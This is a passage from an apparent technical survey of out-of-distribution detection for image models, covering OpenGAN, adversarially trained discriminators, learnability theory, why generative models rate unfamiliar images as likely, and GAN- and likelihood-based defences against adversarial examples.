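When outliers were used to choose the model, the discriminator beat reconstruction error in every BiGAN comparison. On digits and house numbers, switching from pixels to features helped about as much as switching to the discriminator, or more. But those outliers came from the same four classes as the test outliers, and the operator of a real screen rarely has examples from the relevant classes in advance.

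In a harder test, the discriminator was chosen using outliers from one dataset and tested on outliers from others. Operating on features, OpenGAN-0 never scored below an AUROC of 0.934. A pixel-based discriminator chosen using CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.550 on handwritten digits. An ordinary pixel-based classifier trained with those photographs as outliers scored 0.101 on the digits, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The generator therefore seems to prevent some overfitting to the available outliers.

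In street scenes, though, even with a well-chosen discriminator, OpenGAN-0 was slightly worse than the plain class-probability score at finding pixels that belonged to unlabelled objects such as strollers, with an AUROC of 0.709 against 0.721. Training on real outlier pixels improved the results, giving an AUROC of 0.861 for an ordinary classifier and 0.885 for the full OpenGAN.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compared OpenGAN with newer detectors on eight outlier datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, OpenGAN scored 0.971 on features and 0.818 on pixels. The best detector scored 0.995. It had no generator and used a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, to measure how far an input's features were from those of the nearest familiar class. With the 100-class CIFAR-100 as the familiar data,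 OpenGAN on features was slightly ahead, at 0.958 against 0.951.

By 2022, state-of-the-art detection of ordinary outliers no longer required a GAN. OpenGAN's reported results may also be somewhat inflated. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that it runs the discriminator in training mode, which leaks information between the images in a batch, so an image's score can depend on which other images are tested with it.

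### When someone attacks the detector

Azizmalayeri and colleagues were mainly concerned with deliberate evasion. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which is too little for a person to notice. The usual step-by-step attack targets the detector's own familiarity score. It can push outliers towards a familiar score, familiar images towards an unfamiliar one, or both.

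Their headline finding is that almost all earlier detectors did worse than chance. This holds fully when the attacker alters both kinds of image, in which case all 26 earlier combinations of model and score fell below an AUROC of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker altered only the familiar images, nine stayed above 0.5, and when he altered only the outliers, twelve did. Some of the results are as follows:

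| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Vision transformer, feature distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarially trained classifier (HAT) | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD) | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

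An AUROC of 0.000 means that the attacked outliers almost always scored as more familiar than the attacked familiar images. The column for attacked outliers is the most relevant to someone trying to get an input past a screen. The last column applies when the attacker also controls the harmless inputs, which is less common. But someone who can alter harmless inputs could cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the screen off.

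Some earlier defences had appeared robust because their designers tested them with attacks on the classifier rather than on the detection score. OSAD, for example, scored 0.813 when the attack tried to make its classifier mislabel images, but only 0.544 when the attack targeted the detection score.

ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence, and it builds on OpenGAN. Its training works as follows:

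1. Take a classifier that has undergone adversarial training, meaning training on attacked images, and remove its last layer so that it outputs features.
2. Attack each real image to make it look unfamiliar, and train the discriminator to score its features as familiar anyway.
3. Attack each real outlier, here a photograph of food, to make it look familiar, and train the discriminator to score its features as unfamiliar.
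4. Have the generator produce features from noise, and train the discriminator to score these as unfamiliar too.
5. Train the generator to fool the discriminator, and repeat.

The generated features need no separate attack, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. In a version of ATD that worked on pixels, also attacking the generated images slightly lowered the score measured with both sides attacked, from 0.560 to 0.546.

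Much of ATD's robustness comes from its adversarially trained classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary one, the AUROC with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029. When they kept the adversarially trained classifier but trained the discriminator without attacks, the AUROC was still 0.511. All of their main ablations kept the generator, so they don't show how much it contributes.

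ATD was clearly better under attack than the detectors it was compared with, but it was far from reliable. An AUROC of 0.693 means that when both familiar images and outliers are attacked, ATD rates an outlier as more familiar than a familiar image about three times in ten. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.553, barely better than guessing. ATD's designers ran these tests themselves and relied mainly on one attack method with a single random start, although they gave that attack 100 steps against ATD and only 10 against the other detectors. They also tried attacks built on seven other detectors, which lowered ATD's AUROC to 0.865 at worst.

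### Learning from familiar data alone

Most of these methods used real outliers somewhere, if only to choose settings. A detector that trained only on familiar data and worked on anything else would be far more convenient. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) examined when this is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC.

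Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as it trains on more familiar examples. The error must fall at the same rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. If every possible pair is allowed, detection isn't learnable for any useful set of detectors.

Detection is difficult because normal and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, some of a hospital's normal scans might look exactly like scans from a machine it has never used. The detector should accept these ambiguous images if scans from the new machine are rare, and flag them if such scans are common. The training data is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the outliers are, but Fang and colleagues proved an impossibility result for that measure too.

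Fang and colleagues showed that, even when overlap is ruled out, fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so meeting it gives little assurance in practice.

They also found conditions under which detection can be learned. If the familiar data comes from one of a limited number of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can do nearly as well as possible on both the familiar data and every kind of outlier that might accompany it. They argue that this can happen when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect a universal detection algorithm.

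Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the amount of data needed vary from case to case and put no limit on the detector's complexity. Even so, ruling out overlap between the in-distribution and OOD data did not guarantee that detection was learnable, because the two distributions can lie arbitrarily close together, and a finite sample isn't enough to locate the boundary between them.

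Detection is learnable if every outlier is guaranteed to be more than a distance τ from all familiar data. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an outlier, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the distributions of familiar data and outliers don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly.

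The detector in the gap case is a nearest-neighbour search with no generator or discriminator. It needs a known gap and enough examples to cover the familiar data, which could be an impractical number for raw images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties. That is plausible for a photograph of food among pictures of animals and vehicles, but it is a poor assumption about an attacker, who can look for harmful inputs as close to the familiar data as possible.

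## Why can a model rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than its training data?

A discriminator's score doesn't measure how unusual an input is, so an operator might use likelihood instead. The operator trains a generative model on familiar inputs, computes the density it gives to each new input, and rejects any input whose density is below a threshold. Christopher Bishop proposed this rule for neural networks in 1994. It works only if unfamiliar inputs get low densities, but in 2018 researchers found that a model can give them much higher densities than its training data.

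### House numbers and photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on the SVHN house numbers. They also trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST clothing and tested it on MNIST digits.

The reported likelihoods are in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model would need per pixel value to encode an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

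| Glow trained on | Training images | Held-out images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

The gap between 3.464 and 2.389, summed over an image's 3,072 pixel values, is about 3,300 bits. Glow therefore gives a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. The whole range of likelihoods was higher for the house numbers, so a few odd images didn't cause the gap.

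The autoregressive model PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder made the same mistake as Glow on both pairs of datasets. After training on celebrity faces, Glow also rated house numbers as more likely than the faces. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely.

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the gap was there throughout. Images of a single flat colour were rated most likely, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model (lower means more likely). A hospital that screened its scans this way might rate a blank image from a broken scanner as more normal than its real scans.

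Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result using the means and variances of the datasets. They approximated the model's log-likelihood near the average image by a quadratic curve. If two datasets have the same average image, then

average log p(unfamiliar) − average log p(familiar) ≈ ½ × Σ curvature × (unfamiliar variance − familiar variance)

where the sum runs over the pixel values. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so data with less variance gets a higher likelihood. House numbers fit this description. Their average image is close to CIFAR-10's, but their total variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the photographs.

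For a simplified Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, the gap becomes

(12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ²

Here the a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise that the flow turns into images. Because squares can't be negative, no choice of weights would make the house numbers less likely on average than the CIFAR-10 images under this approximation. The researchers say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

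The account also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood. But the approximation is rough for images far from the average, and the formula applies only to the simplified version of Glow. In the ordinary version, most of the house-number images' likelihood advantage came from the factor that accounts for how the model stretches space.

### Why high density doesn't mean high probability

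A distribution simple enough to compute by hand has the same problem. Draw 3,072 values independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of the resulting point x is

log p(x) = −1,536 log(2π) − ½|x|²

where |x| is its distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where all the values are 0. But the squared distance is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so nearly every sample lies close to √3,072, or 55.4, from the centre. A typical sample's log-density is 1,536 below the centre's.

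Now suppose the unfamiliar data has the same mean and half the variance. It lies about 39.2 from the centre, and its log-density averages 768 higher than that of the familiar data. Familiar log-densities have a standard deviation of only 39, so the two ranges practically never overlap. A screen that rejected low densities would accept all the unfamiliar data, even though the model matches the distribution of the familiar data exactly.

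The distribution would still almost never produce such a point. The probability of landing in a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in 3,072 dimensions volume grows very fast with distance from the centre. A shell at radius 55.4 has about e¹⁰⁶⁵ times the volume of one at 39.2, if the thickness of each is the same fraction of its radius. This outweighs the inner shell's density, which is e⁷⁶⁸ times higher. Nearly all samples fall in a region called the typical set, which here is a thin shell that excludes the densest point.

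Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put this in a form that applies to any dataset. If the incoming data has distribution Q, its average log-likelihood under a model P is

average log p = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how badly the model describes Q. The second is the entropy of Q, which measures how varied the data is and doesn't depend on the model at all. In the example, the terms are as follows:

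| | Familiar data (variance 1) | Unfamiliar data (variance ½) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the model | 0 | 297 |
| Entropy | 4,359 | 3,294 |
| Average log-density | −4,359 | −3,591 |

The unfamiliar data's score falls by 297 because the data doesn't fit the model, but rises by 1,065 because the data is less varied. House numbers are plainer than photographs, and digits are plainer than clothing, which would also explain why the effect disappears when the training data and the unfamiliar data are swapped.

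### Testing for a typical likelihood

If familiar inputs have middling likelihoods, a screen could flag those that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test for a batch of M inputs. The batch passes if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the model's entropy. They estimated H by averaging −log p over the training images. To set ε, they drew many batches of M held-out familiar images, computed the left-hand side for each, and chose a limit that 99% of the batches would pass.

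The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 5% of familiar batches in these experiments. NotMNIST consists of printed letters.

| Model and training data | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
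| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | Digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | Letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

PixelCNN happened to give letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, so larger batches didn't help. The same happened with Glow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images looked even more typical than held-out faces. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images per batch.

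Many very different inputs can have the same likelihood. In the bell-curve example, a point with one value of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros lies at a typical distance from the centre, so it passes the test, even though the distribution would essentially never produce a single value that large.

The need for batches is also a serious limitation. A hospital could test a day's output from one scanner, but it couldn't pick out one suspicious file among a thousand ordinary ones.

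### Dividing by a background model

Another fix tries to remove the part of the likelihood unrelated to what makes an input familiar. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a PixelCNN trained on clothing images gave higher likelihoods to images with more black pixels (correlation 0.85). Digit images have a lot of black background, so they received high likelihoods regardless of what was in the foreground.

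One group of researchers originally noticed the problem in DNA. A model trained on sequences from known bacteria gave likelihoods that depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C. That share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and an unknown species can easily have the same share as a known one.

Their remedy was to train two models and compare them:

1. Train one model on the familiar data as usual.
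2. Make a damaged copy of the data by replacing a random share of the pixels or letters, usually 10–20%, with other values.
3. Train a second model with the same design on the damaged copy. It should learn the general background but not the finer patterns.
4. Score each new input by log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the second model. Flag the inputs with low scores.

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the likelihood ratio. The table shows the AUROC of the plain likelihood and of the ratio, averaged over ten runs.

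| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Bacteria known before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The bacteria are the most realistic test, because laboratories do meet species that nobody had identified when the model was trained. The ratio beat every alternative tried, including several based on classifiers, but it still ranked about one pair in four incorrectly. It did better on bacteria genetically further from the known ones.

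Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage with the help of other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also report that simulated outliers can serve this purpose. A poor choice could matter a great deal, as the bell-curve example shows. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the incoming data cancels in a ratio, leaving

average score = KL(Q ‖ background) − KL(Q ‖ model)

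Suppose the background model is a bell curve with variance 2. The familiar data then scores 297 on average and the narrower, unfamiliar data scores 681, so the ratio still ranks the unfamiliar data higher. If the background instead has variance ½, the scores are 471 and −297, and the familiar data correctly ranks higher. Entropy cancels in both cases, but only the second background resembles the unfamiliar data.

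Such ratios also seem to work poorly with variational autoencoders. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, this led other researchers to develop a variant that adjusts the autoencoder to fit a single input and measures how much that input's likelihood improves.

### Correcting for the complexity of an image

A file compressor such as PNG can serve as the background model, with no training. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, observed that simple images get high likelihoods. When they simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose at every step. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model had a correlation between −0.9 and −1 with the length of the compressed file.

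Their score subtracts that length:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher score is more suspicious. A flat grey square takes few bits to encode with the generative model but even fewer with a compressor, so it scores high. A familiar photograph should score low, because the model has learned regularities in such photographs that are not built into a general-purpose compressor.

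The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The method in the second results column flags images whose likelihood is far above or below the average, which amounts to a typicality test on one image at a time. The methods in the last two columns use FLIF, a modern lossless compressor.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood, Glow | Distance from average likelihood, Glow | Complexity score, Glow | Complexity score, PixelCNN++ |
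|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.585 | 0.716 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 | 0.535 |

The correction works very well on simple images and much less well on photographs of other things. On TinyImageNet, PixelCNN++ scored 0.642 with the plain likelihood, slightly better than with the correction. Some of this is expected, because TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10.

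Even the weaker results may overstate how well the method detects unfamiliar images. Serrà and colleagues compared the unfamiliar images with the model's training images, not with new photographs of the same kind. With Glow, the method got an AUROC of 0.618 when comparing held-out CIFAR-10 photographs with the training images, although a detector of unfamiliar images should get 0.5. Part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects Glow's better fit to its own training images.

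The choice of compressor also matters. With Glow trained on clothing, the score's AUROC on digits was 0.997 with FLIF and 0.841 with PNG, but 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing. But on house numbers, JPEG2000 was the best of the three. The score has no settings to tune in the usual sense, but an operator has to pick a compressor, and these results don't show how to choose one for a kind of input the operator hasn't seen.

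### Counting the directions in which an input can vary

Kamkari and colleagues proposed a geometric fix in 2024 that uses the local intrinsic dimension of an input, roughly the number of independent directions in which the input could change and remain plausible under the model. A street scene can change in many more ways than a flat grey square, which can change in little except brightness and colour.

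A model can give a nearly low-dimensional region a high density but a negligible probability, because the region has so little volume. Suppose one region of image space is 1 unit wide in all 3,072 directions, and another is 1 unit wide in 1,000 directions and 0.001 wide in the other 2,072. The second region's volume is smaller by a factor of 10⁶²¹⁶, so even if its density is 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times higher, its probability is lower by a factor of 10²²¹⁶. The model would give inputs in the second region a far higher likelihood but almost never generate them.

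The detector therefore accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. A low likelihood is suspicious as before, and a high likelihood with a low dimension suggests that the input lies in such a thin region. Both numbers come from the trained model, so the operator needs neither a batch nor a background model. Kamkari and colleagues reported that the method matched or beat other detectors built on the same generative models. But it can't separate two groups of images with similar likelihoods and dimensions, and two collections of varied photographs could well be similar in both.

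Earlier evidence also suggested that dimension contributes to the problem. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe flows restricted to a lower-dimensional surface that, after training on images of clothing, correctly rated images of digits as less likely than clothing. Their entropy formula doesn't apply directly to such models.

The dimension method also works with diffusion models. They still need some such correction, because the entropy formula holds for any model with a density over the full space of images. Diffusion models also allow a different score: the operator can add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. This score doesn't use the likelihood, but it is a form of reconstruction error, which also tends to be low for simple images.

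### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object in principle to judging an input by its density. If a program can convert an image file to another format and back without loss, the two versions contain the same information. A detector with unlimited data and computing power should therefore give the same verdict on both, but a verdict based on density can change with the format.

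When an invertible function f changes the description of a single number x, the density changes too:

new density at f(x) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. Suppose f is the cumulative distribution function F, so that u = F(x) is the share of the data that lies below x. The slope of F at x is p(x), so the density of u is p(x)/p(x), which is 1 for every data point.

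For the standard bell curve, the value 0 has a density of 0.399 and the value 3 has a density of 0.0044, about 90 times lower. In the new coordinates, which replace each value with its cumulative probability, they become 0.5 and 0.9987, and both have a density of 1. A density threshold now accepts all inputs or rejects them all. A typicality test can't distinguish inputs either, because every input has exactly the average log-density.

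The same construction works in any number of dimensions by converting one coordinate at a time, each conditional on the ones before it. Le Lan and Dinh also prove two stronger results. Changing only one coordinate can give the data almost any pattern of densities, including one that reverses the original ranking. And in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So forcing the data into a known shape, such as a bell curve, doesn't settle which points are outliers.

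Ordinary pixel values can cause the problem too. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones and even fewer in one shade of dark grey. The near-black pixels were about 1,000 times as common as the white ones, but they were spread over a range of colours about 1,000 times as large, so both had the same density. A person would notice the white pixels, but a screen using the exact density would flag only the dark grey ones, which are hard to see.

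Le Lan and Dinh see no reason to expect the densities that result from real image formats to be right for detecting anomalies. One objection is that nobody encodes photographs to confuse a detector, and that people may have good reason to prefer pixels to a contrived alternative. Le Lan and Dinh accept that real formats are rarely contrived, but the formats still reflect design choices in cameras, sensors and resizing software that have nothing to do with detecting anomalies.

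A ratio of two densities is unaffected by a change of coordinates, because both are divided by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels. Bishop's original rule amounts to a ratio whose background density is uniform over pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh prefer an explicit background, because the designer must then state what they expect anomalies to look like. A discriminator's score is also a ratio, so it is unaffected too, but its background is whatever the generator produces.

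### Is the data or the model to blame?

In 2021 Lily Zhang and colleagues offered a less radical explanation: the models are wrong. House numbers aren't photographs of animals or vehicles, so the true density of CIFAR-10-style photographs should be zero for them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the two kinds of image never overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers a log-likelihood of minus infinity, whatever their entropy. Real models don't, so if there is no overlap, some model error must be involved.

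The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Would a perfect model still fail? | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the data | Yes, if unfamiliar inputs are possible under the model and much simpler | Cancelling the entropy with a ratio |
| Choice of representation | It can, depending on the coordinates | Stating what anomalies look like |
| Model error | No, if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap | Better models |

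The model-error account therefore depends on unfamiliar inputs being strictly impossible under the training distribution, which is hard to defend for ordinary photographs. Le Lan and Dinh point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes every image possible. A tiny overlap is also enough. If one photograph in a trillion were a house number, a perfect model would have to spread that share over all the house numbers, so each would need about 40 bits more than under a model of house numbers alone. But a Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on house numbers needed only 2.057 bits per dimension for new ones, about 4,300 fewer bits per image than the CIFAR-10 model needed for new photographs. Even with the extra 40 bits, the house numbers would still be rated far more likely than the photographs.

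The design of the model does affect the result, however. Flows usually turn a single bell curve into images, but a dataset may consist of separate clusters, such as trousers and shoes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that stretching one cluster to cover several leaves high densities in the gaps between them. They trained a flow on two-dimensional data in two clusters and tested it on points midway between them. The average log-likelihood of these points was −4.87 with a single bell curve, close to the −3.25 of the real data, and −40.11 with two bell curves.

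They then trained Glow on just the trousers and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST. Switching from one bell curve to two lowered the average log-likelihood of digits from −1,372 to −2,680, and the digits no longer scored above the clothing. But clusters can't fully explain the problem, because models with a single bell curve still rated unfamiliar inputs as more likely than their training data even when trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone. The method also requires someone to sort the training data into clusters, and Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets because the full datasets would have needed many clusters.

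Other researchers attribute the effect to what the networks learn. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite studies in which flows and similar networks learned generic image features, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which house numbers share with photographs. A model that has learned such features fits house numbers well without having trained on any, so the KL penalty is small and entropy determines the ranking. The entropy and model-error accounts are compatible in this respect.

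The representation argument explains less about the original experiments. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues used gives the probability of an exact combination of pixel values, not a density. Converting an image losslessly to another format doesn't change that probability, yet PixelCNN still rated the house numbers as more likely than the photographs. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proofs don't carry over directly to such models, though they note that the choice of how to divide inputs into discrete values raises a similar problem. Their argument is better read as a reason why density can't be a universal measure of strangeness, however good the model is. Entropy is the more convincing explanation for the results with house numbers and photographs.

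### Does any repair work on every pair of datasets?

None of the repairs with published figures reported here works on every pair of datasets. Typicality fails when the unfamiliar inputs have the same likelihoods as the training data, the complexity score does poorly when both datasets are photographs, and likelihood ratios got a quarter of the bacteria comparisons wrong. Success at separating clothing from digits, or photographs from house numbers, is weak evidence of success on harder pairs, because in both cases the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the training images, and these methods correct for that difference.

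Some repairs have also been hard to reproduce. One of them, WAIC, trains several generative models and scores each input by its average log-likelihood minus the variance across the models, so inputs that the models rate very differently score lower. According to a comparison by Serrà and colleagues, WAIC's inventors reported an AUROC of 1.000 on house numbers and 0.766 on digits. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 on digits with five models. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues couldn't reproduce the reported performance either.

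Labels and real outliers help more than corrections to the likelihood. In the same comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, a classifier trained on a separate collection of outliers scored 0.933, while the best generative model scored 0.736. A generative model trained on outliers scored only 0.685, so the classifier's advantage doesn't come from the outliers alone.

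Theoretical results also give little hope of a universal fix. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can beat chance against every possible kind of outlier, which fits the learnability results of Fang and colleagues. An operator therefore needs some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. A hospital that mainly worries about faulty scanners, for example, can collect blank and garbled scans and test a likelihood ratio or complexity score on them. It would learn much less from this about how the same score handles a clear scan of a disease missing from the training data.

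## Can these models stop evasion by an attacker who knows about them?

Several defences try to catch or undo an evasion attacker's changes by putting a generative model in front of the classifier. Some reject any input that the model can't rebuild or considers unlikely. Others purify the input and classify the result. Their designers reported very good results, but most of these defences failed against attacks designed to beat them.

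The experiments mostly use two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates once whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same amount in its chosen direction. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which is slower and usually much stronger, takes many small steps to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

### Defense-GAN

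Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed never showing the classifier the input itself. The defender trains a Wasserstein GAN on clean images, then handles each incoming image x as follows:

1. Draw R random starting points for the noise z.
2. From each starting point, take L gradient steps that reduce |G(z) − x|², the squared distance between the generated image and the input.
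3. Keep the z that gives the smallest distance, and call it z*.
4. Classify G(z*) in place of x.
5. If the remaining distance |G(z*) − x|² is above a threshold, flag the input as a possible attack.

The search resembles AnoGAN's. A generator trained on clean digits should be able to produce a 7, but not a 7 with an attacker's faint pattern of pixels over it, so the copy should keep the digit and lose the pattern. Clean images should change very little, because the distance from a real image to the closest generated one would shrink to zero if GAN training worked perfectly. Defenders don't need to know anything about the attack, and they can add the defence to a classifier already in use.

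Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers with 200 steps and ten starting points. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the defence, including the starting points. The table shows accuracy under attack, first without the defence and then with it.

| Classifier | Digits (MNIST), Carlini–Wagner | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14.1% → 98.9% | 10.2% → 87.9% |
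| B | 3.2% → 91.6% | 10.2% → 62.9% |
| C | 12.6% → 98.9% | 13.9% → 89.6% |
| D | 3.2% → 98.3% | 8.2% → 87.5% |

On digits, classifier A was 99.7% accurate with no attack, so the defence appeared to undo nearly all the damage. An adversarially trained version of A scored only 7.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but this comparison was unfair to adversarial training because the researchers had trained it only on FGSM images.

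Images of clothing were harder to defend than images of digits, particularly in the black-box tests. In these tests, the attacker trained a substitute classifier on 150 real images and some synthetic ones, used it to create FGSM images, and sent those to the real system. Accuracy with the defence was between 88% and 94% on digits but between 37% and 59% on clothing. This was partly because the attack changed every pixel by 30% of its range, enough to make some clothing hard for a person to recognise. When the attack changed pixels by only 10%, one of the defended classifiers got 88.4% of the clothing right, compared with 51.3% at 30%.

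The defence depends heavily on the search settings. With 100 steps, accuracy on attacked digits was 53.3% from one starting point and 94.6% from twenty. Adding steps helped only up to a point. Between 400 and 1,600 steps, accuracy on clean digits rose from 98.7% to 99.6%, but accuracy on attacked digits fell from 93.3% to 90.8%. With enough steps, the generator begins to reproduce the attacker's pattern as well as the digit.

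The remaining distance worked well for detecting altered digits when the search was thorough. But very small alterations, which an attacker would prefer, were difficult to catch without many false alarms.

Defense-GAN can only be as good as its generator. When classifier A had to tell men from women in photographs of faces, Defense-GAN raised its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 4.6% to 82.1%, still well short of the 96.5% it had without an attack. Other researchers later tried Defense-GAN on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, and the classifier was right about 21% of the time. The generator's copies were so poor that a person couldn't recognise the objects in them.

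### PixelDefend and MagNet

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used likelihood instead of a GAN. They trained a PixelCNN on clean images and compared each input's likelihood with those of the N training images:

p = (1 + number of training images with a likelihood no higher than the input's) / (N + 1)

A small p means the input is less likely than almost all the training data. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the lowest possible value is about 0.00002. Changing pixels by about 3% of their range systematically lowered the likelihood.

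This is consistent with the high likelihoods of house numbers, which are simpler than photographs. An attacker's pattern adds fine, irregular detail, which makes an image harder to predict pixel by pixel. Song and colleagues also found that random noise lowered the likelihood while barely affecting the classifier, so a low score does not distinguish an attack from other noise. They also noted that the model easily detects changes that lower the likelihood but not changes that raise it.

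PixelDefend purifies an image one colour value at a time. It replaces each value with the one to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, given the values already processed, but never changes it by more than 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. A larger limit can remove more of an attack but increases the risk of changing what the image shows.

On CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, the defence raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. With the defence, a classifier that had also trained on FGSM images reached 70%. On clean images, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 85%.

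Meng and Chen had earlier built a defence, *MagNet* (2017), from autoencoders. A detector rejects any image that differs too much from an autoencoder's rebuilt version of it. For photographs, the detector also checks whether the classifier gives noticeably different answers for the two versions. A reformer then replaces each accepted image with its rebuilt version, which should remove any small alteration that the detector missed.

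MagNet was designed to resist a gray-box attacker, who knows the classifier's weights and that MagNet is in use, but not the weights of its autoencoders. Its designers didn't claim that it could resist an attacker who knew everything. To make the autoencoders' weights harder to guess, MagNet trains several reformers and picks one at random for each input.

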